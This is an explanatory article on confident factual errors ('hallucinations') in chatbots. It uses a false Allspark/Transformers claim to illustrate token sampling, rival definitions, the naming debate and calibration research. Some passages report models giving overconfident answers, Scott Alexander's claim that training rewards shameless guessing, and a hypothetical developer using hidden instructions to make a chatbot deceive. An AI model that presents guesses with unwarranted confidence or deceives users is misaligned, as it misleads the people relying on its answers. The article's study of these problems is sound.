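# Confident factual errors in chatbots

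## The Allspark claim and how a chatbot answers a factual question

A confident factual error is a false statement that a chatbot makes in the same assured tone as its true ones, which makes it hard to notice. Researchers usually call these errors hallucinations. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that have learned from a very large body of text to assign probabilities to what comes next in a text. Further training enables the model to hold a conversation.

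A small example is the false claim that the Allspark appears in the 1986 animated film *The Transformers: The Movie*. The powerful object in that film is the Matrix of Leadership, while the Allspark is from Michael Bay's 2007 live-action film *Transformers*. No original report of a chatbot making this claim has been found, so the example is only an illustration.

### The two films

Both films concern the Autobots and the Decepticons, two factions of shape-changing robots from the planet Cybertron. In the 1986 film, the Autobot leader, Optimus Prime, dies after a battle and leaves the Matrix of Leadership to Ultra Magnus, promising that its power will light the Autobots' darkest hour. The Matrix can destroy Unicron, a planet-sized robot that eats other worlds, so Unicron offers the wounded Decepticon leader, Megatron, a new body in exchange for getting rid of it. Megatron, remade as Galvatron,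 seizes the Matrix and tries to threaten Unicron with it, but he cannot make it work, and Unicron swallows both him and the Matrix. A young Autobot called Hot Rod then reaches the Matrix inside Unicron, activates it, becomes the new leader Rodimus Prime and uses its power to destroy Unicron. *The Transformers*, Apple TV's store page for the film, also describes the Matrix as the only hope against Unicron.

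The Allspark of the 2007 film is a large metal cube and the source of all life on Cybertron. It vanished long ago and ended up on Earth, where a secret government agency had the Hoover Dam built around it. The Autobots want to use the cube to restore Cybertron, and the Decepticons want to use it to conquer the universe. In the final battle, a teenager named Sam Witwicky rams it into Megatron's chest, killing Megatron and destroying the cube. Unicron plays no part in the story.

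### The history of the word

The name "Allspark" is newer than the 1986 film. *Transformer afterlife*, an article in the fan-written encyclopedia TFWiki, traces "spark", the word for a Transformer's soul, to the cartoon series *Beast Wars*, and "Allspark" to its sequel, *Beast Machines*. In *Beast Machines*, the Allspark was the realm that every spark comes from and returns to at death, though the series more often called it the Matrix. Later fiction preferred "Allspark", presumably to distinguish the afterlife from the Matrix that Autobot leaders carry.

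TFWiki's *Allspark (disambiguation)* dates the Allspark as an afterlife to 1999 and as a life-giving object to 2007. Neoencyclopedia's *Spark (Transformers)* credits the word to the writer Robert N. Skir, who used it on a web page of July 21, 1999 in reply to a fan's question about *Beast Machines*. Skir first applied it to the Oracle, a computer in the series, and in November of that year to the Matrix. Both are fan sources, but they agree that the word dates from 1999, 13 years after the 1986 film.

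The AllSpark got its name late in the production of the 2007 film. The filmmakers started with the Matrix as their plot device, but *The Matrix* had made that word unusable. According to TFWiki's *AllSpark*, the cube was called "the Energon Cube" for most of the production, and it still has that name in the film's novelisation. The producer Don Murphy was never quite happy with that name, and the filmmakers eventually took "AllSpark" from *Beast Machines*. The article also describes the cube as a cross between the Matrix of Leadership and Vector Sigma, a computer that gives Transformers life in the original cartoon.

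This history would not be enough to make the claim true, even though "Allspark" was for a time another name for the Matrix.

The word "Allspark" did not exist when the 1986 film came out. The film contains a talisman, and *Beast Machines* later gave the name "Allspark" to an afterlife.

### Real parts, false combination

The claim is false, but it combines real elements of the franchise. There is an Allspark, and the plot of the 1986 film centers on an object of great power. A reader who half remembers the films sees no strange name or impossible date, and a reader who has seen neither has little reason to doubt the claim. Yet anyone can check it in a minute against a plot summary, and the answer does not depend on opinion.

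Language models have made similar errors about the same films. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles without access to outside documents. In one of these articles, *Transformers (film series)*, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote that Hugo Weaving played Sentinel Prime. Sentinel Prime is a character in the series, but Weaving voiced Megatron.

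In LLMpedia's *Transformers (film)*, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 correctly matched Weaving with Megatron and described the hunt for the Allspark. But it said the world premiere was at the Gibson Amphitheatre in Los Angeles on June 12, 2007, when the film actually premiered in Seoul on June 10. The named theatre and exact date make the sentence read like a reference book entry.

Not every model makes the Allspark mistake. The LLMpedia article *Allspark*, written by GPT-5-mini, correctly places the object's first appearance in the 2007 film, though it lists Michael Bay as the creator and leaves out *Beast Machines*.

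Sometimes the user introduces the falsehood. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun asked ChatGPT about a *Good Will Hunting* scene that refers to Hitler. The film has no such scene, but ChatGPT described one vividly. By contrast, a chatbot can wrongly place the Allspark in the 1986 film even when the question contains no false premise.

### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, but a rare name may be split into several. "Allspark", for example, might become "All" and "spark", though the split varies from model to model.

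Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which often has 100,000 entries or more. A formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and T is a setting called the temperature. The software that runs the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply.

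Sampling means picking a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. It is one reason the same question can get different answers. A low temperature shifts probability towards the most likely token, and at a temperature of zero the software always picks that token.

### Pretraining and post-training

The scores depend on the model's parameters, often many billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts each next token in a very large collection of web pages, books and other text. For every prediction, the training program computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text continues with "Matrix" and the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7. At a probability of 0.01, it is about 4.6. The program then changes the parameters slightly to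 lower the penalty.

Training on trillions of tokens puts a great deal of factual information into a model's parameters, because a model that has learned the plot of a film is better at predicting sentences about it. But the parameters do not store this information as a list of facts with sources, and the model cannot go back to the pages it was trained on when it later answers a question.

A pretrained model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions, as in a quiz. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on example conversations, ratings of its replies by people or other models, and rewards for tasks that software can check. Post-training makes direct answers in full sentences more likely, and it can make "I don't know" either more or less likely. The model still writes its replies one token at a time.

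### One question, from prompt to reply

Suppose a user asks, "What object defeats Unicron in the 1986 film?" The chat software puts the developer's standing instructions before the question, adds markers at the start and end of the user's turn, and converts everything into tokens. The model computes probabilities for the first token of the reply, and the software picks one. These two steps repeat for each new token, and soon the reply reads "The object that defeats Unicron is the".

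Suppose the model now assigns a probability of 80% to "Matrix", 15% to "All" and 5% to "Autobot", which would begin "Autobot Matrix of Leadership". (These numbers are invented, and a real model would spread some probability over thousands of other tokens.) Sampling at a temperature of 1 picks "All" about 15% of the time. The model then continues from text that includes "All", so "spark" is very likely to follow, and the rest of the sentence can be as fluent as it would have been after "Matrix".

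Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the chance of "All" to about 3%, and lowering it to zero eliminates it. This helps only because the true answer has the highest score in this example. If a false answer scores highest, a temperature of zero will produce it repeatedly. Saeed and Razniewski set the temperature to zero in all their runs and still found false claims in the articles.

The software doesn't look the fact up in a plot summary or database at any step in this sequence, and the same calculation produces both the true answer and the false one. Many recent chatbots write out reasoning before they reply. This can help, for instance if the model recounts the plot scene by scene and mentions the Matrix along the way, but the model also predicts this reasoning one token at a time.

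### Closed-book answers and answers with search

Such an answer is closed-book, meaning that the model relies on what it learned in training, without search or documents. To test the accuracy of closed-book writing, Saeed and Razniewski had a second model split articles into single claims, up to ten per article, and compare each claim with Wikipedia's article on the same subject. For GPT-5-mini, on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and was insufficient to settle the other 30.5%. Some of the unsettled claims may also be false, so the 1.2% is better read as a minimum than as the full error rate.

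Other systems consult documents before they write. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a later paper from the same project, gives the example of STORM, which bases its encyclopedia articles on retrieved sources. Chatbots do something similar when they have a search tool. The developer's instructions describe the tool and how to request it. Instead of answering, the model writes a request, perhaps a query for the plot of the 1986 film. Software outside the model recognises the request, runs the search and adds text from the results to the conversation. The model then continues from text that mentions "Matrix" and "Unicron" in the same passage, which makes "Matrix" a much more probable next token.

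Only the search step consults anything outside the model, and it does not always happen. Some products search by default or let the user require a search. In others, the model's output determines whether a search happens, and a question about a well-known film may not trigger one. Even after a search, the model produces its answer by next-token prediction, so it can misreport a page that is correct. It can also accurately repeat an error from a page it found.

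Search also makes it harder to tell where an answer came from. Saeed and Razniewski excluded retrieval from their project partly because outside passages make it hard to separate what the model learned in training from what it took from those passages. A chatbot's reply about the 1986 film might take the release date from a linked page and the object's name from training, without indicating which came from where.

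## What counts as a hallucination

The Allspark claim is false, but whether it is a hallucination depends on the definition. Some researchers compare a model's output with a text in the prompt, others with the training data, and others with facts about the world, so they can classify the same sentence differently. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of how different fields use the term, found no consistent definition.

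### Output that the source does not support

The oldest definition still in use comes from research on programs that turn one text into another. In machine translation, a hallucination was a translation unrelated to the original sentence. In summarisation, it was anything in the summary that the document did not support. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), by Ji and colleagues, gave the standard wording, which defines a hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content".

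Researchers in this tradition separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. Suppose a user pastes in a plot summary of the 1986 film and asks for a shorter version. If the Allspark destroys Unicron in the short version, the error is intrinsic, because the Matrix destroys him in the pasted summary. If the short version adds that a film about the Allspark came out in 2007, the addition is extrinsic, even though it is true. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797, a date that may be right but is not in the reference text.

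Counting true additions as hallucinations makes sense when the source should be the only authority, as in a summary of a medical consultation. It makes less sense for a closed-book question, which has no source. Taken literally, the definition would make "the Matrix of Leadership" and "the Allspark" equally extrinsic. Researchers have therefore looked for something else to use as the source.

### Output that the training data do not support

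*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, defines an extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data and that the prompt neither supports nor refutes. An intrinsic hallucination is output that conflicts with the prompt.

They distinguish both from factuality, which is correctness as judged by an outside authority, because people may disagree about the authority, whereas the prompt and the training data are fixed. The remedies also differ. A model can avoid a hallucination by declining to answer, but that doesn't supply the missing fact, as retrieved documents can.

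By this definition, an outdated answer is not a hallucination. A model whose training data end in September 2023 may still name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris games. The answer is wrong but matches what the model learned. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), however, lists statements that used to be true as a type of hallucination.

The definition is hard to apply because few people can search a commercial chatbot's training data. Bang and colleagues build many of their questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. A wrong answer then conflicts with Wikipedia, but another page in the training data may have contained the same mistake.

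### Plausible falsehoods

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) define hallucinations as "plausible falsehoods", judged against facts about the world. They divide the set of plausible texts, X, into valid texts, V, and errors, E. When the errors studied are hallucinations, E contains every plausible text with at least one plausible falsehood. A misspelled greeting is an error but not a hallucination, and "I don't know" is valid.

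The paper also mentions a rival definition, output not grounded in the training data or prompt, and points out that its proof that errors arise even from error-free text covers both. This is because the proof assumes training data with no false statements, and such data cannot support a false claim. Real training data do contain false statements, so a chatbot can repeat one and produce output that is false but still grounded in its training data, which the rival definition would not count as a hallucination.

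Kalai and colleagues also use the older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic." Their example of an intrinsic hallucination is a miscount of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK." In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, though the prompt shows only one. They define an extrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the training data or external reality. An extrinsic hallucination can therefore be true under Ji's definition but not under theirs, so figures for "extrinsic hallucination" from different papers may not be comparable.

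Huang and colleagues classified hallucinations differently in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023). A factuality hallucination contradicts real-world facts or can't be verified against them. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instruction, the text in the prompt or the reply's own logic. The second category is so broad that it includes a wrong final step in an equation, which most people would call a mistake.

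Kees van Deemter criticised classifications of this kind as unclear in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024), which examines how researchers classify hallucinations and omissions in programs that turn data into text. He proposed a synthesis based on logic. The Allspark error shows why logic helps. A text adds information if the data do not entail everything in it, and omits information if it does not entail all of the data. Writing "Allspark" for "Matrix" does both, so a scheme that treats additions and omissions as separate errors would count one wrong word twice. A chatbot's closed-book answer is harder to analyse this way because there is no definite set of data to compare it with.

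In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, Reiter (2025) objects to treating hallucination as a yes-or-no property. One of his examples is a basketball report that says Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and Isaiah Thomas added 15. Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. A chatbot could make the same kind of error by answering a question about the 1986 Transformers film with "The powerful object in the live-action film is the Allspark". Reiter would count any statement that leads the reader to a false belief, even if the statement is true.

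### Confidence and the choice of reference

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, add the condition that the reply must not express uncertainty. A wrong answer such as "Perhaps the Allspark, but I'm not sure" would not be a hallucination, because the reader has a warning. They audited 91 papers from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

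They then divide confident errors by repeating the question with different wording, instructions and sampling settings. If any version produces the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". The name comes from experiments in which people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, the error is a "confabulation". If the chatbot never gives the right answer but expresses uncertainty at least once, they do not count the error as a hallucination.

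These labels apply to a question rather than to a single reply. A user may therefore get a flat false answer that does not count as a hallucination, because the model would have answered "I don't know" if prompted differently. In tests of two small open models, confabulations made up 36% of errors under plain instructions. When researchers added an instruction inviting the models to admit uncertainty, that share fell to 4%, while the share labelled as uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%.

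In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) try to fit rival definitions into one scheme. Under their scheme, anyone who calls a reply a hallucination should first specify a reference world (such as a document, a database or the real world), the part of it available to the model, and a rule for which source to follow when sources conflict. A reply contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. Claims that the standard doesn't settle are classed as unknown.

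In the opening example, a prompt gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this reply a hallucination, while one who works on factual questions might not. The scheme makes such disagreements visible but cannot settle them, because it does not determine which reference world the user had in mind.

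Liu and colleagues also exclude errors that come from incentives, such as when training has taught a model to answer confidently when it is uncertain. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with their formula, which depends only on whether a claim is false. It would also rule out many of the errors that Kalai and colleagues set out to explain.

### Copied and invented falsehoods

A chatbot can repeat a falsehood from its training text or produce one that appears nowhere in it. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, searched large collections of training text for the facts behind models' false statements and sorted the errors into three types:

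- **Type A:** the correct fact was in the training text, but the model still got it wrong.
- **Type B:** the training text contained the false statement, or the model took a statement out of context.
- **Type C:** the training text contained neither the correct fact nor the false one.

When models named the wrong colleges for US senators, the right ones were often in the training text, which makes these errors Type A. When models wrote code that relied on non-existent software packages, the package names often appeared in the training text exactly as written, which makes these errors Type B. Ravichander and colleagues count all three types as hallucinations, while Bang and colleagues would exclude a falsehood that the training data support. A common misconception copied from the web therefore counts as a hallucination only in Ravichander and colleagues' benchmark.

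The Allspark claim would probably be Type A, since plot summaries that name the Matrix are easy to find online. But a single fan post that names the wrong object would make it fit Type B as well, and the wording of the types allows this overlap. Finding a false sentence in the training text also does not prove that the model got the claim from that sentence.

### Variants of the Allspark claim

In the simplest case, a chatbot claims without searching that the Allspark is in the 1986 film, and no page in its training data puts it there. The verdicts below cover whether the claim is a hallucination in other circumstances.

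| Circumstances | Unsupported by the prompt or source | Unsupported by the training data | Plausible falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No page makes the claim | No source to compare | Yes | Yes |
| A fan page in the training data makes it | No source to compare | No | Yes |
| A fan page found by search makes it | No | No | Yes |
| The user's question presupposes it | No for the premise, yes for added details | Disputed for the premise, yes for added details | Yes |
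| A later story renames the Matrix "Allspark" | No source to compare | Yes, if the story came out after training | Depends on which name counts |
| The user asked for an alternative plot | No | Yes, if taken literally | No |

In December 2024, Google's AI overview described *Encanto 2: A New Generation*, a film that does not exist. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the result and traced it to a wiki where fans post invented sequels. When he called it a hallucination, readers objected that the model had correctly summarised the page that the search returned. Willison conceded that it was not a classic case but still applied the term to the overview system as a whole, because the system had made false statements about the world. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) gives a similar example of a hallucination, a Google overview that presented an April Fool's story about microscopic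 bees powering computers as fact.

A user's question may contain a false premise, as in "How does Hot Rod use the Allspark against Unicron?" A reply that accepts the premise is faithful in the narrow sense that it agrees with the prompt. The invented *Good Will Hunting* scene about Hitler was an error of this kind. Most test designers count such replies as hallucinations. HALoGEN has 1,500 prompts about meetings between people whose lifetimes did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, and a reply that fails to reject the meeting counts as a hallucination. Bang and colleagues also test models on things that do not exist. Taken literally, though, their definition of extrinsic hallucination would exclude a premise that the prompt supports.

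If a new official story said that the Matrix had always been the Allspark, it would become correct to call it that, even though nobody in the 1986 film uses the name. A model trained before the story came out might then be right without any support in its training data. The training-data definition is stricter in this case, because it would count a true claim as a hallucination, but it is more lenient in the case of the fan page.

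If a user asks for a new ending to the film and the chatbot writes one in which Hot Rod finds the Allspark, that ending conflicts with everything in the training data about the film. A literal reading of the training-data definition would make it a hallucination. That is clearly not the intention, and Ravichander and colleagues leave creative tasks out of their benchmark. The invented ending makes no claim about the real film, but it would be false if the chatbot later presented it as the real plot.

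A lie is also different, because a liar says something they believe is false in order to deceive. None of these definitions of hallucination requires a belief or an intention. If a developer used hidden instructions to make a chatbot say that the Allspark appears in the 1986 film, the reply would follow its prompt, and the developer would be the one who intended to deceive.

### The dispute over the word

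Computer scientists were using "hallucination" long before chatbots. Pearson (2024), in *Why "Hallucination"?*, found the word in a 1982 technical report by John Irving Tait, who used it for a text-analysis program that found what it expected in a text, regardless of what the text contained. AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?* mentions a much later attribution, to a New York Times article of February 2023. The word was neutral in image processing, where a 1999 paper on enlarging pictures of faces described all the added pixels as hallucinated, whether they were good or bad.

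#### "Bullshit"

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater made the best-known case against the word "hallucination" in *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024). They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished a liar, who wants to hide the truth, from a bullshitter, who does not care what it is. They argue that a hallucination is a failure of perception, which normally keeps track of the world. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* gives the example of Macbeth, who sees a dagger that is not there but whose eyes are usually reliable. A language model perceives nothing, and no step in producing its text checks whether it is true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater conclude that its output is at least "soft" bullshit, meaning speech that is indifferent to truth, whether or not it is meant to mislead.

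This label applies to true answers too, so anyone who wants to count the false ones still needs another word for them. Pearson sees the label's breadth as its strength, because it reminds users that everything a chatbot writes is an attempt to sound right. The premise that chatbots are indifferent to truth is also questionable, since Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that models' internal activity carries information about whether their statements are accurate. KMWorld's *On Chat AI and BS* accepts that true and false answers come from the same process but still defends "hallucination". It rejects "fabrication" because the true answers are fabricated too, and "lie" because the model has no intentions.

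#### "Confabulation"

In medicine, confabulation means producing false memories without intending to deceive, often after brain damage. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) reports Smith and colleagues' argument that "confabulation" is a better term than "hallucination", which implies that a model perceives. Some medical writers also find "hallucination" stigmatising. Hicks and his co-authors reject "confabulation" too, because it suggests the model fills gaps only when it is wrong. Kim and colleagues find "confabulation" too narrow for general use and reserve it for errors that persist through every rephrasing.

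#### "Shameless guesses"

The blogger Scott Alexander proposed a third name in Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026). He compares a model to a pupil who does not know the answer to an exam question. A guess might earn a point and carries no penalty, so the best strategy is always to guess, and only embarrassment stops people from inventing whole essays. He argues that training rewards correct guesses and does not punish wrong ones. He adds that researchers have seen internal features related to deception become active while a model hallucinates. He considered calling the errors lies, but friends talked him out of it because the model has no better answer to hide.

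Commenters on Astral Codex Ten disputed several of these premises. One correctly pointed out that pretraining penalises wrong predictions. The exam analogy works better for later tests that give no credit for "I don't know". Another doubted that deception-related activity shows that a model knows it is guessing. Brain activity can differ between true and false memories even when a person is equally willing to endorse both, so an internal difference is not the same as awareness. Others preferred the term "confabulation", or "bullshitting" in the sense of a student padding out an essay.

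The two sides also disagree about who benefits from the word. The networking blog post *Worth Reading* (2026) calls "hallucination" a marketing masterstroke, because people are often not responsible for their hallucinations, whereas a company is responsible for shameless guesses. A commenter on Alexander's post worried instead that a milder new name would make a bad reputation look better. Pearson agrees that the word has been useful to promoters of AI, but he sees no evidence in its history that anyone coined it for that purpose.

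#### A word for every mistake

Mike Caulfield, who teaches people how to check online claims, calls "hallucination" a "nearly worthless" term in a passage quoted by Willison (2025) in *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate*. He says it used to mean made-up claims that no known source contained or implied, but then people began to use it for any error or imperfect summary. His example was a photograph that Google's AI Mode sometimes misidentified. Willison notes that the wrong answers correctly summarised misinformation on the web.

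The history only partly supports Caulfield, since Tait's program in 1982 misread a text it had been given. But his distinction has practical value because better sources could fix a summary of a bad web page, while an invented claim has no source to correct. Not everyone uses the word so broadly. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) contrasts hallucinations, which are obvious and easy to catch, with false answers that sound convincing. In that usage, the Allspark claim might not be a hallucination, whereas for Kim and colleagues its confident tone helps make it one.

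## What it means for a chatbot to be confident

Researchers use "confidence" for at least four things: the probability of the tokens in an answer, the probability of the answer's meaning, the number or phrase a model gives when someone asks how sure it is, and the assertive tone of the text. One can be high while another is low, so calling the Allspark claim "confident" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which one.

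### Probabilities of tokens and of meanings

In the invented example from the first section, the model gives "Matrix" a probability of 80%, "All" 15% and "Autobot" 5%. But "Autobot Matrix of Leadership" names the same object as "Matrix", so the probability of that meaning is 85%.

The gap grows when the model is free to phrase the whole sentence. "The Matrix", "It's the Matrix of Leadership" and "Hot Rod opens the Matrix" might each have a probability of a few per cent, even if nearly every possible reply names the Matrix. The probability of a meaning k is the sum over all replies z that express it:

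P(k | question) = Σ p(z | question)

Nobody can list every possible reply, so researchers estimate the sum by sampling. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues drew 50 replies to each question at a temperature of 1, reduced each reply to a short answer, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. If 43 of the 50 replies named the Matrix and seven named the Allspark, the confidence would be 86%.

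*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the meaning of a model's replies to the same question varies. The researchers sampled ten replies, put two replies in the same group if each implied the other, and computed the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each group. Entropy is zero when every reply means the same thing. With natural logarithms, an 85–15 split between two answers gives 0.42, and an even split gives 0.69.

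Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulations" to mean wrong answers that change from one random sample to the next, while Kim and colleagues use the word for almost the opposite, errors that persist however the question is worded.

### Stated confidence and tone

A stated confidence, such as "95%" or "fairly sure", is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that training text teaches a model how people express certainty but not how reliable those people are. Stated figures do follow accuracy to some extent in the tests described below, so the argument is too strong if it means that they carry no information. But a model can write "95%" without that number matching the probability it gave the answer. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal signals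 for accuracy and for stated confidence are nearly unrelated.

Readers can judge a chatbot's tone from its answer, without asking how sure it is. "The Allspark defeats Unicron" is assertive because it contains no "perhaps" or "I think". In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) found only a moderate correlation between how much a model hedges and how uncertain it is about the meaning of its answer. A mismatch between the two predicted hallucinations better than uncertainty about meaning alone. By changing the internal feature that governs hedging, they cut confident hallucinations in short answers by about 30%.

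The table gives three possible replies to the question about Unicron, again with invented figures.

| Reply | Probability of the first token that names the object | Probability of the meaning | Stated confidence, if asked | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Allspark", after an unlucky draw | 15% | 15% | 95% | Assertive |
| "The Allspark", as in nearly every sample | 97% | 98% | 95% | Assertive |
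| "I think it was the Matrix, but I may be wrong" | 60% | 98% | 60% | Hesitant |

The first two replies look identical to a reader. Asking again would probably reveal the error in the first, because most new samples would name the Matrix, but it would not reveal the error in the second. Measured confidence also depends on which token is measured. Once "All" is in the text, "spark" may have a probability of 99%, so a program that measured only "spark" would rate the unlucky draw as almost certain.

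### Calibration and how to measure it

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. Among all answers given at 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. If C is the confidence and Z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, perfect calibration means:

P(Z = 1 | C = c) = c

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

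ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right. All 100 answers fall in one bin, so the ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20, and the chatbot is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Adding 100 answers at 60% confidence, of which 70 are also right, creates a second bin with a gap of 0.10 and brings the ECE for all 200 answers to 0.15. Average confidence is now 75% and accuracy is 70%, so comparing the averages would show only five percentage points of overconfidence. Underconfidence in the second bin offsets part of the overconfidence in the first.

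A chatbot can have a low ECE even if its stated confidence doesn't help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a chatbot that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence has an ECE of zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that such a constant gives right and wrong answers the same score. In a more extreme example from Kalai and colleagues, a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error.

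Many researchers therefore also report the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. In the example of 100 answers given with 90% confidence, the 70 right ones contribute 0.01 each and the 30 wrong ones 0.81 each, which averages to 0.25. The score would have been 0.21 if the chatbot had stated 70% for every answer, and zero if it had stated 100% for the right answers and 0% for the wrong ones.

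ECE figures from different papers are hard to compare because the result depends on the bins. Some researchers use ten bins of equal width, while others put the same number of answers in each bin. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. Even a perfectly calibrated chatbot is wrong on about ten of every 100 answers it gives with 90% confidence, and the Allspark claim could be one of those ten.

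### Before and after post-training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested pretrained models from the AI company Anthropic with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probability a model gave each letter closely matched how often that letter was correct, and this calibration improved with model size. Showing the options was essential, because without them a model would divide probability between answers such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", although both are right. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

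"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested whether models can assess their own answers. A model answered an open question and was then asked whether that answer was true. The probability it gave to "True", called P(True), separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and did so better when the prompt also showed other answers the model had produced. For a second measure, P(IK), short for "I know", models were trained to predict whether they would answer a question correctly before proposing an answer. Models trained to do this on trivia questions could partly predict their success on arithmetic and code, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated there.

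*GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) compares GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training. It plots the probability the model gave to each lettered option against how often that option was right, using part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Before post-training, the points lay close to the diagonal that marks perfect calibration. After post-training, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback (training that rewards the kinds of replies people prefer), calibration was clearly worse. The plots cover only the probabilities of single letters, so they do not show how well GPT-4's tone or stated confidence matched its accuracy.

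Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that pretraining tends to make a model's confidence match its accuracy. Suppose a pretrained model gives its favoured answers a probability of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability away from those answers would lower the penalty that pretraining minimises, so training should tend to remove the mismatch. This requires that the model can predict, before its first token, roughly which answers it is likely to give. Training that rewards preferred replies or correct results does not push the model to remove the mismatch in this way. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no easy improvement of this kind remains, but the rest of the explanation is a conjecture supported by experiments.

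In more than 650 experiments, nearly all pretrained models of every size were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many post-trained models were overconfident. Among three versions of the small model Mistral 7B, the one trained further on example conversations stayed fairly well calibrated, while one that also had preference training was much worse. Step-by-step reasoning also made models poorly calibrated on mathematics, though pretrained models tended to be underconfident in this case. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up too small a share of the samples.

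Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the GPT-4 comparison on six newer open models, using the probabilities of the answer letters as the measure of confidence. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.06 for the pretrained versions and 0.19 for the post-trained ones. Adding the markers that divide a conversation into turns raised the post-trained average to 0.22. Accuracy improved slightly at each step.

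They then asked the post-trained models how likely a given answer was to be right, placing the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, depending on how they asked. A user who gets the Allspark answer and replies "Are you sure?" is therefore using the format that produces higher confidence. The model would probably report lower confidence if the user presented the same claim as their own.

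### Stated confidence in recent models

Researchers measure stated confidence by asking a chatbot to give a number for its confidence in every answer, which few users do. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

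Whether models were overconfident depended heavily on difficulty. They were overconfident on hard logic problems but generally underconfident on science trivia. One test asked models to guess a person's likely age at death and estimate the chance that the guess was close. The researchers checked these estimates against official life tables. When the guess had to fall within one year, models gave a 34% chance on average, but the true chance was about 10%. People show the same pattern. A likely reason is that confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder, so a model can seem cautious on familiar subjects and still be far too confident on obscure ones.

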